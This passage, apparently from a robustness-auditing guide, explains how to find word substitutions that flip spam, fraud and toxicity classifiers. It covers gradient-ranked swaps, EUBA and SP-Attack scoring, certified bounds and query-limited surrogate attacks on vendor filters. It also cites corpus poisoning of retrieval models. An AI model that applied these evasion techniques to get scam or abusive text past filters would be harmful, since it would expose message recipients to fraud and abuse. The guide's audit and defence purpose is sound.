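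Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Perturbations Propagate*, a study of how altered text affects language models, that replacing words can change how a text is split into tokens, so that positions in the original and edited texts no longer match. The auditor should therefore submit the whole edited message to the filter as plain text, as a sender would, rather than put the new token straight into the model. A search limited to the filter's own vocabulary will also miss any flips caused by words outside it, and scam messages are full of unusual names and spellings.

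### How large the errors are in practice

Li and colleagues compared estimated and true changes in loss for an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, on film reviews. They looked for substitutions that lower the loss, to make texts useless for training other people's models. An audit uses the same arithmetic with the sign reversed. They report one result for a network with random weights and two for a trained network that had learned to rely on a marker revealing each review's label.

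| Network | True change in loss | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| Trained, one result | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Trained, another result | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimates had the right sign but were too small by factors of about 25, 306 and 11. The missing subtraction may account for part of the gap. Errors this large are a good reason not to treat an estimate as a forecast of the new score, but they are of little use for judging the ranking, since shrinking every estimate by the same factor would not change the order.

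In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured how accurately the gradient ranks token swaps. They studied search engines that match a query to a passage by comparing their embeddings, and looked for swaps that would make a planted passage match many queries. The gradient's top-ranked swap was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. With about 30,000 tokens to choose from, a random guess would be the best one about 0.003% of the time. The gradient is therefore far better than chance, but an auditor who tested only its top-ranked swap would usually miss the best one.

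Chan and colleagues tested the ranking on six language models. At randomly chosen positions, they shortlisted the 50 tokens with the largest estimated increase in loss, tested each one, and kept the most damaging token if it raised the loss. For comparison, they put a random token at each position the search had changed. The gradient-guided edits disrupted all six models more than the random ones did. However, the guided search tested up to 50 tokens at each position, while the random method tried only one, so some of the guided search's advantage came from the testing rather than the gradient. A fairer comparison would test 50 random tokens at each position and keep the most damaging one.

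None of these measurements comes from a spam or fraud filter. An auditor can make one by taking 20 messages, choosing five positions in each, and testing every word in the vocabulary at each position. This takes 3 million forward passes, or about half an hour at the speed Xu and colleagues achieved on news stories. The auditor then checks where the gradient ranked the substitution that tested best at each position. The average rank over the 100 positions indicates how many candidates the audit needs to test.

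### Ranking only the permitted words

The highest-ranked words are often useless because the gradient doesn't measure whether the message still makes sense. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed letters in most of their experiments, and readers could usually still recognise the word. They expected word substitutions to damage the meaning much more, so they added rules when they adapted HotFlip to a word-level classifier of film reviews. The embeddings of the old and new words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and both words had to be the same part of speech. The search could not replace common function words such as "the", or swap a word for another form of itself.

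Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two substitutions, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's label for a scathing review. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models. That conclusion depends heavily on the rules. Xu and colleagues changed the labels of 93.5% of film reviews by replacing a single word, using a different classifier and requiring only that the original and altered sentences have a cosine similarity above 0.8. For a fraud filter, the HotFlip rules would exclude many substitutions that would still let a scam work.

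Strict rules also reduce the need for a gradient. If they leave ten permitted words at each of 30 positions, the auditor can test all 300 substitutions directly and get exact results. When the permitted list is longer, building it before ranking saves time. Li and colleagues instead ranked every substitution first, then worked down the list until one met their similarity rule. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5, the search replaced "charming" with "award-winning". At 0.9, it used "lovely", a much closer synonym, but ran far more slowly because it had to reject most of the high-ranked candidates first.

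### Flips that need several edits

An audit that allows two or three substitutions can't just take the top two or three from one table, because each edit changes the rates at the other positions. In "your account is not safe", replacing "not" may reverse the effect of any change to "safe". A greedy search instead makes the best single edit, recomputes the gradient on the edited message, and repeats. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this kind of search to alter a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from copying it. At each step, the search chooses the position and replacement token with the largest estimated effect.

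Greedy search can miss a successful sequence of edits because it keeps only the best edit at each step. For example, if a message scores 3.0, edit X might lower the score to 1.0 and edit Y to 1.4. If the best follow-up to X reaches 0.3 and the best follow-up to Y reaches −0.2, greedy search keeps X and misses the flip. A beam search keeps several partly edited messages at each step, so a beam of two would keep both X and Y and find the flip. HotFlip scores a sequence of edits by adding up their estimated effects, each computed on the message just before that edit. With a beam of ten and three edits, this takes at most 30 gradient computations, whereas testing every substitution at every step would take up to 27 million forward passes.

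Ebrahimi and colleagues tried both searches on a classifier that reads news stories character by character, allowing changes to at most 10% of the characters. With a beam of ten, they made the classifier choose a wrong label with a confidence of 0.9 on more than 90% of the stories. Greedy search did worse, especially when they required high confidence. When the confidence in the wrong label only had to exceed 0.5, they changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

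The choice of positions also matters. Su and colleagues compared testing the top 150 candidates at one random position in a 30-token passage with testing the top five at each of the 30 positions, also 150 tests in total. Against one search engine, spreading the tests raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points on one dataset and 17 on another. If none of the 150 candidates helps, their method tests the next five at each position, whereas the random version may choose the same position and repeat the same tests. The original HotFlip formula compares all positions, although Su and colleagues describe the random choice as part of HotFlip. Later versions, including the one that Chan and colleagues used, choose the position at random.

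### Other gradient methods

*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) combines the first-order estimate with a fixed list of synonyms. Before the search, the method lists the words close to each word of the message in counter-fitted embeddings. At each step, it computes one gradient, finds the synonym with the highest estimate at each position, and substitutes the best of these. It repeats this until the classifier's label changes or it has changed a quarter of the words.

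Unlike a search with a shortlist, this method doesn't test several candidates before choosing one. In the worked example, it would substitute C, which doesn't flip the verdict. When the gradient is recomputed at C, the rates are 0.2 and 2.35 instead of 2 and −0.5, and the new estimate for B is −3.07. The method would then replace C with B on the next step and flip the verdict. Recomputing the gradient can make up for a bad first choice if the search is allowed to change the same position again, as it is here.

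Wang and colleagues tested the method on 200 news stories, using an LSTM that classified 90.5% of them correctly. Their method cut the accuracy to 31.0% in 29 seconds. A program that tested every synonym directly took 643 seconds and cut it to 35.0%, while a genetic search cut it to 26.5% but took about 13 hours. They also tested the older method of Papernot and colleagues, limited to the same synonyms, which matches words to the gradient's direction but ignores their distance. It left the accuracy at 61.5%, which suggests that distance is worth including in the estimate. All of these programs could change many words per story. Chiang and Lee found that most neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings are not synonyms, so many of these flips may not be valid.

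An attack can also use the gradient only to choose which words to replace. A2T-MLM uses it to rank the words of a message by importance, and a language model then proposes the replacements. *WADBERT* (2026), a study of a classifier that detects attacks on websites, compares A2T-MLM with four attacks that had no access to the gradient. A2T-MLM had the highest success rate on both datasets. The paper suggests that the gradient ranking may explain this, but the five attacks also differ in how they generate and filter replacements. The paper also warns against comparing their query counts directly, since A2T-MLM gets information from gradients that the other attacks must get through queries.

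Continuous relaxations postpone the long jump between words until the end of the search. The search gives every candidate word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and feeds the filter the weighted average of the candidates' embeddings. Because the weights can change by tiny amounts, the search can follow the gradient in small steps and recompute it after each one. Chuan Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimise such weights as probabilities, with added penalties for poor fluency and changes in meaning. *TextGrad* (2023) also relaxes the choice of which positions to edit. Both methods then draw actual words according to the weights.

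Because a relaxation averages words, the search could settle on a mixture that no real message can reproduce. In the worked example, an equal mixture of A and C scores 1.29, lower than either A at 1.47 or C at 2.02. The auditor therefore still has to test the words drawn at the end. Relaxations also take many gradient computations per message, so they make more sense for edits at several positions than for a single substitution, where one table already covers every possibility.

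*OutFlip* reverses the search by looking for word changes that alter a request's meaning but not the classifier's label. Choi and colleagues wanted to teach a chatbot to recognise requests that it can't handle. They replaced the most important word of a request with one of different meaning, chosen from the 1% of the vocabulary with the lowest estimated loss, and kept the result if the label stayed the same. An auditor could look for false alarms the same way, by changing the word that makes a scam harmful and searching for versions that the filter still flags.

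All these methods depend on gradients that reflect how the filter works. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, list HotFlip among the methods for explaining predictions, because the edits that would break a prediction also indicate which words it depends on. But *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows that a developer can alter a model so that its gradients point to the wrong words. In one altered model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, HotFlip usually wasted its first edit on the first word of the review. In another, it tried all the function words before any that mattered, which made it nearly useless for analysis.

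A filter's owner could make a weak filter look robust in this way, and training methods that flatten the gradients could do so by accident. To guard against both, the auditor can test an equal number of randomly chosen substitutions on the same messages. If the gradient's candidates flip the verdict no more often than the random ones, a low number of flips is weak evidence that the filter is robust, because the gradient may be failing to identify effective substitutions. The auditor should then switch to a search that uses only the filter's scores.

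## Checking the candidates and scoring the filter

Testing the ranked substitutions gives the auditor a list, for each message, of words that flip the filter's verdict. To compare two filters, or two versions of one filter, the auditor has to reduce thousands of these lists to a few figures. Xu and colleagues (first posted January 2024; revised version in *Expert Systems*, July 2025) propose one score for each word and one for the whole filter.

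### A score for each word and one for the filter

A word's score is its flip capability, κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa), which is the share of correctly classified messages whose label the word can flip by replacing a single word. The filter's score is its single-word robustness, ρ, which is the share of message-word pairs in which no such replacement flips the label.

We can compute both with the toy filter for "claim your refund today". "Claim", "refund" and "today" each add 1 to the raw score, "your" adds 0, and the filter subtracts 2 and flags anything above 0. Suppose "prize" adds 1 and "now" adds 0.5, and the auditor tries four replacement words: "lunch" (−0.5), "hello" (0.2), "meeting" (0.4) and "urgent" (1.5). The table gives the lowest raw score each word can produce in any position.

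| Message (raw score) | lunch | hello | meeting | urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim your refund today (1.0) | −0.5, flip | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| claim your refund now (0.5) | −1.0, flip | −0.3, flip | −0.1, flip | 1.0 |
| claim refund prize today (2.0) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| κ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the first message, replacing "refund" with "lunch" causes a flip, but replacing "your" with "lunch" does not. A flip at one position is enough for the message to count toward the word's κ. The average κ is (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4, or 1/3. Of the 12 message-word pairs, 8 have no flip, so ρ is 8/12, or 2/3.

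The two results add up to 1, as they always do. With n messages and V words, each word's κ is the number of flips in its column divided by n. Adding up the columns and dividing by V gives

average κ = all flips / (n × V).

The pairs without a flip are the rest of the table, so

ρ = (n × V − all flips) / (n × V) = 1 − average κ.

The attack success rate is the fraction of messages with at least one flip. In the table it is 2 out of 3, if the auditor ignores meaning. If all four flips were in one message, it would be 1 out of 3, and if they were spread over all three messages, it would be 3 out of 3, but ρ would be 2/3 either way. A filter can therefore have a high ρ and still be easy to fool, because a sender needs only one word that works.

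### Searching until the flips run out

Xu and colleagues estimate such a table without brute force, using a search called EUBA (efficient upper bound algorithm) that handles each message as follows.

1. Rank all substitutions by the masked gradient estimate, most promising first.
2. Test them in that order. When a word flips the message, record it and skip its other positions.
3. Stop after m failures in a row, and count everything untested as a failure.
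4. Sort the vocabulary by how many messages with the same label each word has flipped so far. Test the words that have not yet flipped this message, each at its most promising position only, and stop again after m failures in a row.

Step 4 can find flips that the gradient ranked too low, because a word that has got many scams past the filter is a good candidate for the next one. The records build up during the search, so the first messages benefit least. An auditor can correct for this by repeating step 4 on those messages at the end. The last line of the published pseudocode also needs correcting, because it subtracts the sum of the κ values from 1 instead of their average.

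EUBA records a flip only when the filter itself produces one, but it counts any flip it misses as a pair the filter withstood. Its estimate of κ can therefore be too low but not too high, and its estimate of ρ can be too high but not too low. If the search missed "meeting" in the second toy message, the estimated average κ would drop from the true 1/3 to 1/4, and the estimated ρ would rise from the true 2/3 to 3/4. The estimate of ρ is an upper bound only for the messages and words in the test, and a different sample could have a higher or lower ρ.

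The search can miss more flips when m is small. With m = 3, it ends after three failures in a row, even if the next candidate would have worked. Xu and colleagues normally used m = 512. If each remaining candidate had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, 512 failures in a row would happen only 0.6% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, they would happen 60% of the time. A 30-word message and a vocabulary of 20,000 words give 600,000 substitutions, and 0.1% of those is 600. A long run of failures is therefore good evidence that flips have become rare, but hundreds may remain.

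For the same reason, two filters should be compared at the same m. A smaller m would make either filter look more robust without changing it. The auditor can run the search at several values of m and report each result. If ρ is still falling at the largest m, the search has not finished.

### What the exact counts show

Xu and colleagues checked EUBA against a complete search of two data sets, news stories sorted by topic and film reviews sorted by sentiment. The filter for both was a BERT classifier. They dropped punctuation and word fragments, which reduced the vocabulary from about 30,000 entries to 20,000.

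| | News stories | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Complete search, hours on one graphics processor | 197 | 115 |
| Exact ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| ρ estimated by EUBA | 91.5% | 86.4% |
| Exact average κ | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| κ that 95% of words reach or exceed | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| κ among the top 0.1% of words | 38.7% | 49.4% |

EUBA's estimates were 2.6 points too high on film reviews and 0.6 points too high on news stories because it missed some of the word-message pairs that flip. On film reviews, its average κ was 13.6% against a true 16.2%, so it found about 84% of those pairs. On news stories it found about 93%. It ran an average of 12,242 tests per film review, about 2% of the 600,000 possible for a 30-word text.

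Xu and colleagues measured the advantage of masked over unmasked ranking, described earlier, in runs of EUBA with m between 128 and 2,048. The unmasked version took so long at m = 2,048 that they left it off their chart. It may have been slower because a poorer ranking scatters the flips further down the list, and each late flip restarts the count of failures. For the same computing time, EUBA came closer to the exact ρ than a variant that tests each word only at its best position.

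The spread of κ is the most surprising result. Nearly every word in the vocabulary, however irrelevant, can flip the classification of at least 1 in 16 news stories and 1 in 9 film reviews if put in the right place. An auditor who inserts random words will therefore find some flips, so the gradient is useful only if it finds them more often than random insertion does.

Seven of the ten strongest words for news stories concern technology. "Linux" alone could flip the classifier's label on 49% of the stories. One word does not turn a sports story into a technology story, so the classifier has probably learned a crude association. Xu and colleagues tested this by deleting the ten strongest words from texts that contained them. Accuracy on news stories hardly changed, so the classifier did not need those words to classify the stories correctly. Deletion reduced accuracy more on film reviews,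 where most of the ten words were negatives such as "never". Some of the flips on film reviews are legitimate, since "never" can turn praise into criticism.

The 38.7% in the last row of the table is more likely the minimum for each word in the top 0.1% than the maximum. The paper says these words can change "as much as" 38.7% of news stories, but the figure for "Linux" is 49%.

MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025), a news item about the study, overstates how concentrated the flips are. It reports that one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary accounts for almost half of all flips in some applications. The exact counts rule this out. Even if each of those words flipped every message, together they would cause only 0.1/9.1, or 1.1%, of the flips on news stories, and 0.6% on film reviews. The news item's figure is probably the share of messages that each top word can flip,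 not the share of all flips that the top words cause. The weakness extends across almost the whole vocabulary, so removing a few dozen top words would fix far less than half of the problem.

The news item also reports that most successful attacks change just one word. In the paper, one-word changes made up 17% to 39% of the successful attacks by three older programs on news stories, and 49% to 67% on film reviews.

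### From strong words to readable edits

κ counts "claim your lunch today" as a flip, although nobody would call it a scam. To find edits that keep the meaning, Xu and colleagues built a second program, SP-Attack. It first runs EUBA and keeps the 50 words with the highest κ. It then tries those words at every position of a message, which gives 1,500 candidates for a 30-word text, and tests randomly drawn candidates until it has 50 flips or has used up the pool. From the flips, it picks the one with the highest value of

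3 × cosine similarity − 20 × (perplexity of edited text / perplexity of original).

The weights strongly favour fluent, low-perplexity text. Suppose one flip has a similarity of 0.95 and raises perplexity by 20%, while another has a similarity of 0.80 and raises it by 10%. The scores are −21.15 and −19.60, so the program picks the second, although the first is closer in meaning. For a fraud audit, keeping all 50 flips and letting people choose would be safer.

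Against the BERT classifier, SP-Attack had success rates of 82.7% on news stories, 93.5% and 82.1% on two sets of film reviews, and 92.1% on texts labelled for hate speech. Against DistilBERT, its rates ranged from 73.2% to 94.2%. SP-Attack beat the best of three older programs in four of these eight tests, even though the older programs could change several words. Against RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, its lowest rate was 68.1%.

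The three competing programs were TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, the last two of which use a language model to propose edits. The results of all three on the BERT news classifier show that the choice of program matters.

| Program | Success rate, any number of words | Successes that changed one word |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 19.3% | 6.9% |
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 11.1% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 32.6% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 82.7% |

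The right-hand column is a little unfair to the older programs. It counts the successes in which they happened to change only one word, but doesn't measure how they would perform if they searched only for single-word edits.

SP-Attack needs few queries per message but many to set up. On film reviews, it used 470 queries per attacked message, against 1,460 for CLARE, but it first used 12,242 queries on each review in the sample for measuring κ. If that sample has 1,000 reviews, the setup takes 12.2 million queries, and SP-Attack uses fewer queries overall than CLARE only after about 12,400 attacked messages. An auditor who needs κ and ρ anyway will already have run the setup queries. The resulting list of strong words needs protection, because anyone who has it can attack the filter without the gradient. Xu and colleagues give the example of an insider who leaks it.

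They then had people rate 100 edited texts from each of two data sets, with two online workers per rating.

| | News stories | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to original, 1 to 5 | 3.47 | 4.02 |
| Fluency, 1 to 5 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Original label still right, SP-Attack | 87% | 93% |
| Original label still right, CLARE | 82% | 83% |
| Original label still right, TextFooler | 80% | 69% |

Multiplying the success rates by the label figures suggests that about 72% of news stories and 87% of film reviews have a one-word flip that keeps the label. These estimates are rough, partly because the raters saw only texts on which all three programs had succeeded, which may be easier to edit than the rest. Each question also named a label and asked whether the rater agreed, which invites agreement, and the ratings included no unedited texts for comparison. Paired raters gave the same answer about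 the label in 83% and 79% of cases, but the same similarity rating in only 31% and 42%.

### Reading the scores

κ is useful for diagnosis because it identifies words to which the filter gives too much weight. But it includes edits that ruin the message, so a bank cannot use it to determine how many scams would get through. ρ has the same limitation. It also combines missed scams and false alarms, so the auditor should compute it separately for scams and for legitimate messages.

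The attack success rate comes closer to what a filter's owner wants to know, but it depends on the search program as well as the filter. The same news classifier looks robust to BAE and fragile to CLARE. A 19% success rate alone therefore shows only that at least 19% of the messages have a flip within the attack's rules. The other 81% may also have flips that the program didn't find. When several programs have attacked the same messages under the same rules, the auditor should count a message as flipped if any of them succeeded.

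A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence about the filter. It may have stopped too early, followed a misleading gradient, or lacked the right word in its vocabulary. The exception is a complete search of a short list of permitted substitutions. If none of them changes the filter's decision on the message, that is proof, but only for those edits and that version of the filter.

None of the four data sets contains fraud. The hate-speech set most resembles what an abuse filter handles, and the BERT classifier was weakest there, with an estimated ρ of 71.4% on test messages. A fraud filter could score better or worse. Xu and colleagues describe κ and ρ as specific to the task, so an auditor has to measure them again for each filter.

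### Reporting uncertainty

A flip rate from a sample of messages needs a confidence interval, a range that accounts for the luck of the draw. If the search flips x of n messages and p = x/n, a good 95% interval for most audits is Wilson's:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 42 flips in 300 messages, p is 14% and the interval runs from 10.5% to 18.4%. If the search flips none of n messages, the upper limit is about 3/n, so zero flips in 300 messages is compatible with a rate of up to 1%. The interval accounts only for the sampling of messages, not for flips that the search missed, so a report should describe its figure as the rate of flips *found* by a named search with stated limits.

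If raters judge only some of the flips, their sample adds uncertainty of its own. Suppose that a search flips 400 of 1,000 scams, and that raters call 70 of 100 randomly chosen flips valid. The estimated rate of valid flips is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. The squared relative errors of the two factors add up:

0.6/(0.4 × 1,000) + 0.3/(0.7 × 100) = 0.0015 + 0.0043 = 0.0058.

The square root is 0.076, so the 95% interval is 28% plus or minus 1.96 × 0.076 × 28%, or roughly 24% to 32%. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the ratings. Rating another 100 flips would narrow the interval more than attacking another 1,000 scams.

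ρ invites a mistake, because 1,000 messages and 20,000 words make 20 million pairs, and treating them as independent gives an absurdly narrow interval. A message near the threshold flips for thousands of words at once. The right approach is to compute the share of flipping words for each message and use the variation between messages. If those shares average 9% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is 1.96 × 15/√1,000, or 0.9 points. Treating the pairs as independent would give about 0.01.

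An auditor who wants only ρ doesn't need EUBA. They can pick 1,000 messages at random, pair each with one random word and test that word at every position, which takes about 30,000 queries for 30-word messages. With an average κ near 9%, this gives ρ to within about 1.8 percentage points, and the estimate doesn't tend to be too high. But random pairs don't provide the list of flips for the engineers.

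High κ values need to be measured again on new messages, because the words at the top of any list are there partly by chance, and a fresh sample removes that effect. If 20,000 words all had a true κ of 10% and independent results, an audit of 100 messages would probably find more than a dozen words with a measured κ above 20%.

Comparisons between filters are more precise when both are tested on the same messages. Suppose a search flips 120 of 500 messages on filter A and 95 on filter B, with 80 flipped on both. The difference is 5 percentage points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of error of 5.1 points, so the filters might be equally robust. But only the 40 messages flipped on A alone and the 15 flipped on B alone contribute to the difference. Using those, the margin shrinks to 2.9 points, so B is clearly more robust against this search.

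The same check applies to published comparisons. SP-Attack led CLARE by 5 points in preserving the labels of news stories, but the margin of error for that lead would be about 7 points even if all 200 answers per program were independent, so the lead may be due to chance. Its 10-point lead on film reviews exceeds the margin of about 6 points.

### Certified bounds

Once several words may change, testing every version of a message is infeasible. A 40-word message with five choices at each position has about 9 × 10²⁷ versions. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted version changes the filter's verdict, made without testing each one.

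*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation to certify messages. For each number in the input, the method finds the lowest and highest values that any permitted word would give it. It passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for the loss. If even the worst loss in that range leaves the verdict unchanged, the message is certified.

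The ranges are often too wide. Take the curved filter from the worked example on ranking, with raw score 1 + 2a + b − 1.5ab, and suppose the permitted words are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). They score 3 and 2, so the filter flags both. The method uses only the fact that a and b each lie between 0 and 1. It adds the lowest value of each term, 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.5, and gets −0.5, which is below the threshold, so it cannot certify the message even though neither word evades the filter. The bound is too low partly because the ranges include points that match no word, and partly because it combines a low 2a with a high ab, which cannot occur together. Training a network to keep the bounds tight helps a great deal, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges widen so quickly with each layer that they become useless for BERT.

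*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses another method, randomized smoothing. The filter classifies many copies of the message, each with random synonym substitutions, and the most common label becomes the result. If the majority is large enough, no permitted substitution can change that result. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with BERT. Its guarantee covers only the synonyms on its list, which would leave out a valid flip such as replacing "account" with "card".

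*RS-Del* (2023) and *CERT-ED* (2024) remove the need for a list by deleting tokens at random from many copies of the message and taking a majority vote on the label. Suppose each copy loses each token with a probability of 90%. After a single substitution, the substituted token is gone from 90% of copies, and those copies are the same whether they came from the original or the edited message. The edit can therefore change the share of votes for "scam" by at most 10 points. If more than 60% of copies of the original vote "scam", more than half still will after any one-token substitution. For r substitutions the maximum change is 1 − 0.9^r, or 27 points for three.

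The filter can't run every possible copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence. If the filter labels 700 of 1,000 copies "scam", the true share is above 66.6% with 99% confidence, which is enough to certify the verdict against one substitution but not three. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the approach to varying deletion rates. Its certificate guarantees that the verdict stays the same under any combination of deletions, insertions and substitutions up to a set number. Each edit changes one token, so replacing a one-token word with a three-token word takes three edits.

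The guarantee applies only to the filter that votes, so an auditor who smooths and certifies a copy of a bank's filter has proved nothing about the original unless the bank also deploys the voting. Voting multiplies the computation needed for each message, and the random edits destroy information: a 40-token scam has about four tokens left after 90% deletion. In the 2022 study, *SAFER* gained some robustness only by dropping from 96% to 82% accuracy on ordinary text. The study's own method certified 90.58% of reviews in one collection and 76.45% in another. *RS-Del* adds adjustable thresholds that trade error rates and robustness between the classes, so a bank could make flagged scams harder to flip by accepting more false alarms.

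A search gives a lower bound on the flip rate, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Suppose a filter with voting built in correctly flags 500 scams, and the auditor allows one-token substitutions. The search finds valid flips for 90 scams, and the certificate covers 310 others. The remaining 100 are undecided, because the search may have missed a flip or the certificate may be too loose. The true flip rate is therefore between 18% and 38%, apart from the small chance that a sampled certificate is wrong. More searching can raise the lower bound, and a tighter certificate can reduce the upper one.

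## Testing with few queries and no gradients

Many text filters belong to vendors who don't share the model, so the auditor has only black-box access. The number of queries then limits the audit, and the kind of output the filter returns determines how much the auditor learns from each query.

### Scores, grades and verdicts

Suppose the toy filter for "claim your refund today" could return its probability, a grade from 0 to 10 (the probability times ten, rounded), or only a verdict. Three replacements for "today" would give these results.

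| Replacement | Score | Grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.731 | 7 | flag |
| now | 0.622 | 6 | flag |
| meeting | 0.599 | 6 | flag |
| lunch | 0.378 | 4 | pass |

With the score, the auditor sees that "meeting" helps a little more than "now". The grade shows that both words help but not which helps more. With only the verdict, both look like complete failures.

With a score, the auditor can also delete each word in turn and see how far the score drops. TextFooler uses these drops to decide which words to replace first. If the filter is very confident, the auditor should convert the probability p back into a raw score with ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities of 0.9990 and 0.9995 look almost the same, but their raw scores differ by 0.69. If the service rounds to two decimals, both appear as 1.00 and the auditor can't tell them apart.

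Commercial services often don't return a precise score. Of the three that Salman and colleagues tested, one returned only a label and two returned whole-number scores. Strict rate limits also kept them from running the full test set repeatedly.

An auditor who sees only verdicts can learn more by starting from a message that the filter barely flags. In the toy filter, "claim your refund now" has a raw score of 0.5. Adding "lunch", worth −0.5, lowers the score to 0, and the message passes. Adding the same word to "claim your refund today" leaves a score of 0.5, so the message is still flagged and the auditor learns little about the word.

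### The good-word experiments

Lowd and Meek measured the value of this feedback in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They took spam that a filter had blocked and added words typical of legitimate mail. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both give each word a weight, but the maximum entropy filter learns the weights together.

Without queries, the attacker had to guess which words would help, for example by comparing how often each word appears in legitimate mail and in spam. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either filter. When the attacker could send test messages and see the verdicts, 30 words were enough. Hiding the filter's output therefore makes such an attack harder but does not prevent it.

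In a linear filter, a good word has the same effect in every message, so a list of good words that took many queries to build can be reused indefinitely. Such lists are less reliable for neural filters, although SP-Attack's high-κ words show that some substitutions work on many messages.

### What a query budget buys

For a 30-word message and a filter that returns a score, the auditor uses 1 query for the original, 30 to delete each word in turn, and 250 to try 50 synonyms for each of the five most important words. That makes 281 queries, so a budget of 10,000 covers 35 messages. The search tests only a sixth of the 1,500 permitted substitutions, and it misses any substitution at the other 25 positions that would change the filter's decision.

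The auditor can instead rank the substitutions on a surrogate, a model that the auditor controls, and submit only the best 20 to the filter. This takes 21 queries per message, including one for the original, so the same budget covers 476 messages. The larger sample makes the measured rate more precise. If the search flips 20% of messages in both cases, the 95% interval runs from 10% to 36% with 35 messages and from 17% to 24% with 476.

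But the two searches would probably find different flip rates. The surrogate search misses any substitution that flips the vendor's filter but isn't among the surrogate's top candidates, and substitutions that flip the surrogate may fail on the filter. Its narrower interval describes only the rate this weaker search finds, and the filter's true flip rate may be far higher.

An auditor can estimate the loss by running both searches on some of the messages. For 20 messages this takes 20 × (281 + 20) = 6,020 queries, which leaves enough to test another 189 messages with the surrogate alone. Suppose the full search flips 12 of the 20, and the surrogate's candidates flip 6 of those 12. The surrogate search then finds about half of the flippable messages, though with only 12 messages the interval runs from 25% to 75%.

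An auditor with few queries should also remove bad candidates before submitting them, because each antonym or broken instruction among the 20 candidates wastes a query. With unlimited queries, the auditor could search under loose rules and have people judge the flips afterwards. People would take too long to read all 9,520 candidates, so a list of permitted words has to remove most of the bad ones.

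### Choosing a surrogate

Flips transfer best between models that process text in similar ways. Earlier research that Salman and colleagues cite found that tokenisation matters most, followed by the network's architecture, the type of embedding and the model's capacity. If the surrogate splits an unusual word into fragments and the vendor's filter has a single token for it, the two models receive quite different inputs. Transfer is also asymmetric, so edits that fool model A may fool model B more often than the reverse. The auditor therefore has to measure transfer from the surrogate to the filter, as the audit uses it.

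Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, recommend training the surrogate on data similar to the target's. They attacked Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, with a surrogate trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments released by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Few fraud auditors will have such similar data, because banks and phone companies rarely publish the messages they train their filters on.

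Public models can save the work of training a surrogate, but they need checking. Salman and colleagues downloaded 33 text-message spam models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and could run only 11. The most accurate of those missed 9.4% of the spam in their test set. If a surrogate already misses a scam message, it can't help much with finding edits that would get that message past another filter.

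To choose a surrogate, the auditor can take 20 messages, make five one-word edits to each, and submit the originals and edited versions to the vendor's filter, for 120 queries in total. The best choice is the surrogate whose scores change most like the vendor's in response to the edits. Agreement on unedited messages is a poor guide to transfer, since two accurate filters will agree on most messages even if they rely on different words. The auditor can use the same 120 results to compare any number of surrogates, because running a surrogate doesn't require querying the vendor's filter.

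An auditor can also rank substitutions using several surrogates with different tokenisers. Averaging the rankings favours substitutions that affect all the surrogates, while taking a few candidates from each gives more variety. Which works better depends on the filter, so both are worth trying on the first few dozen messages.

### Learning from earlier attacks

Gil and colleagues reduced the number of queries by training a second network to imitate HotFlip. They ran HotFlip against the surrogate on 13,815 toxic comments, changing one character at a time until the surrogate gave the toxic label a probability below 0.15. Each step became a training example, with the current text as input and HotFlip's choice of position and new character as the answer. The second network proposed edits 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam search, and needed a similar number of edits to fool the surrogate.

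They then used the generator on 136 toxic comments, editing each one until the surrogate's score fell below 0.5, and compared Perspective's scores before and after, which takes only two queries per comment. Perspective's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments (95% interval 34% to 50%) lost their toxic label, with an average of five changed characters. The 42% includes comments that moved from "toxic" to "uncertain", which a moderator might still review.

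Five annotators called 87.6% of edited toxic comments toxic, against 89.8% of unedited ones, so the edits did little to hide the abuse from people. But those comments came from a different version of the generator than the one used against Perspective. The edits were also misspellings, which usually leave a word recognisable. Whole-word swaps might transfer as well, but would need a separate test of whether they preserve meaning.

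Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, train a simple model on all earlier queries and whether each one succeeded, data that other programs throw away. They use the model to predict which words in the next message are worth replacing, so they don't have to delete every word in turn.

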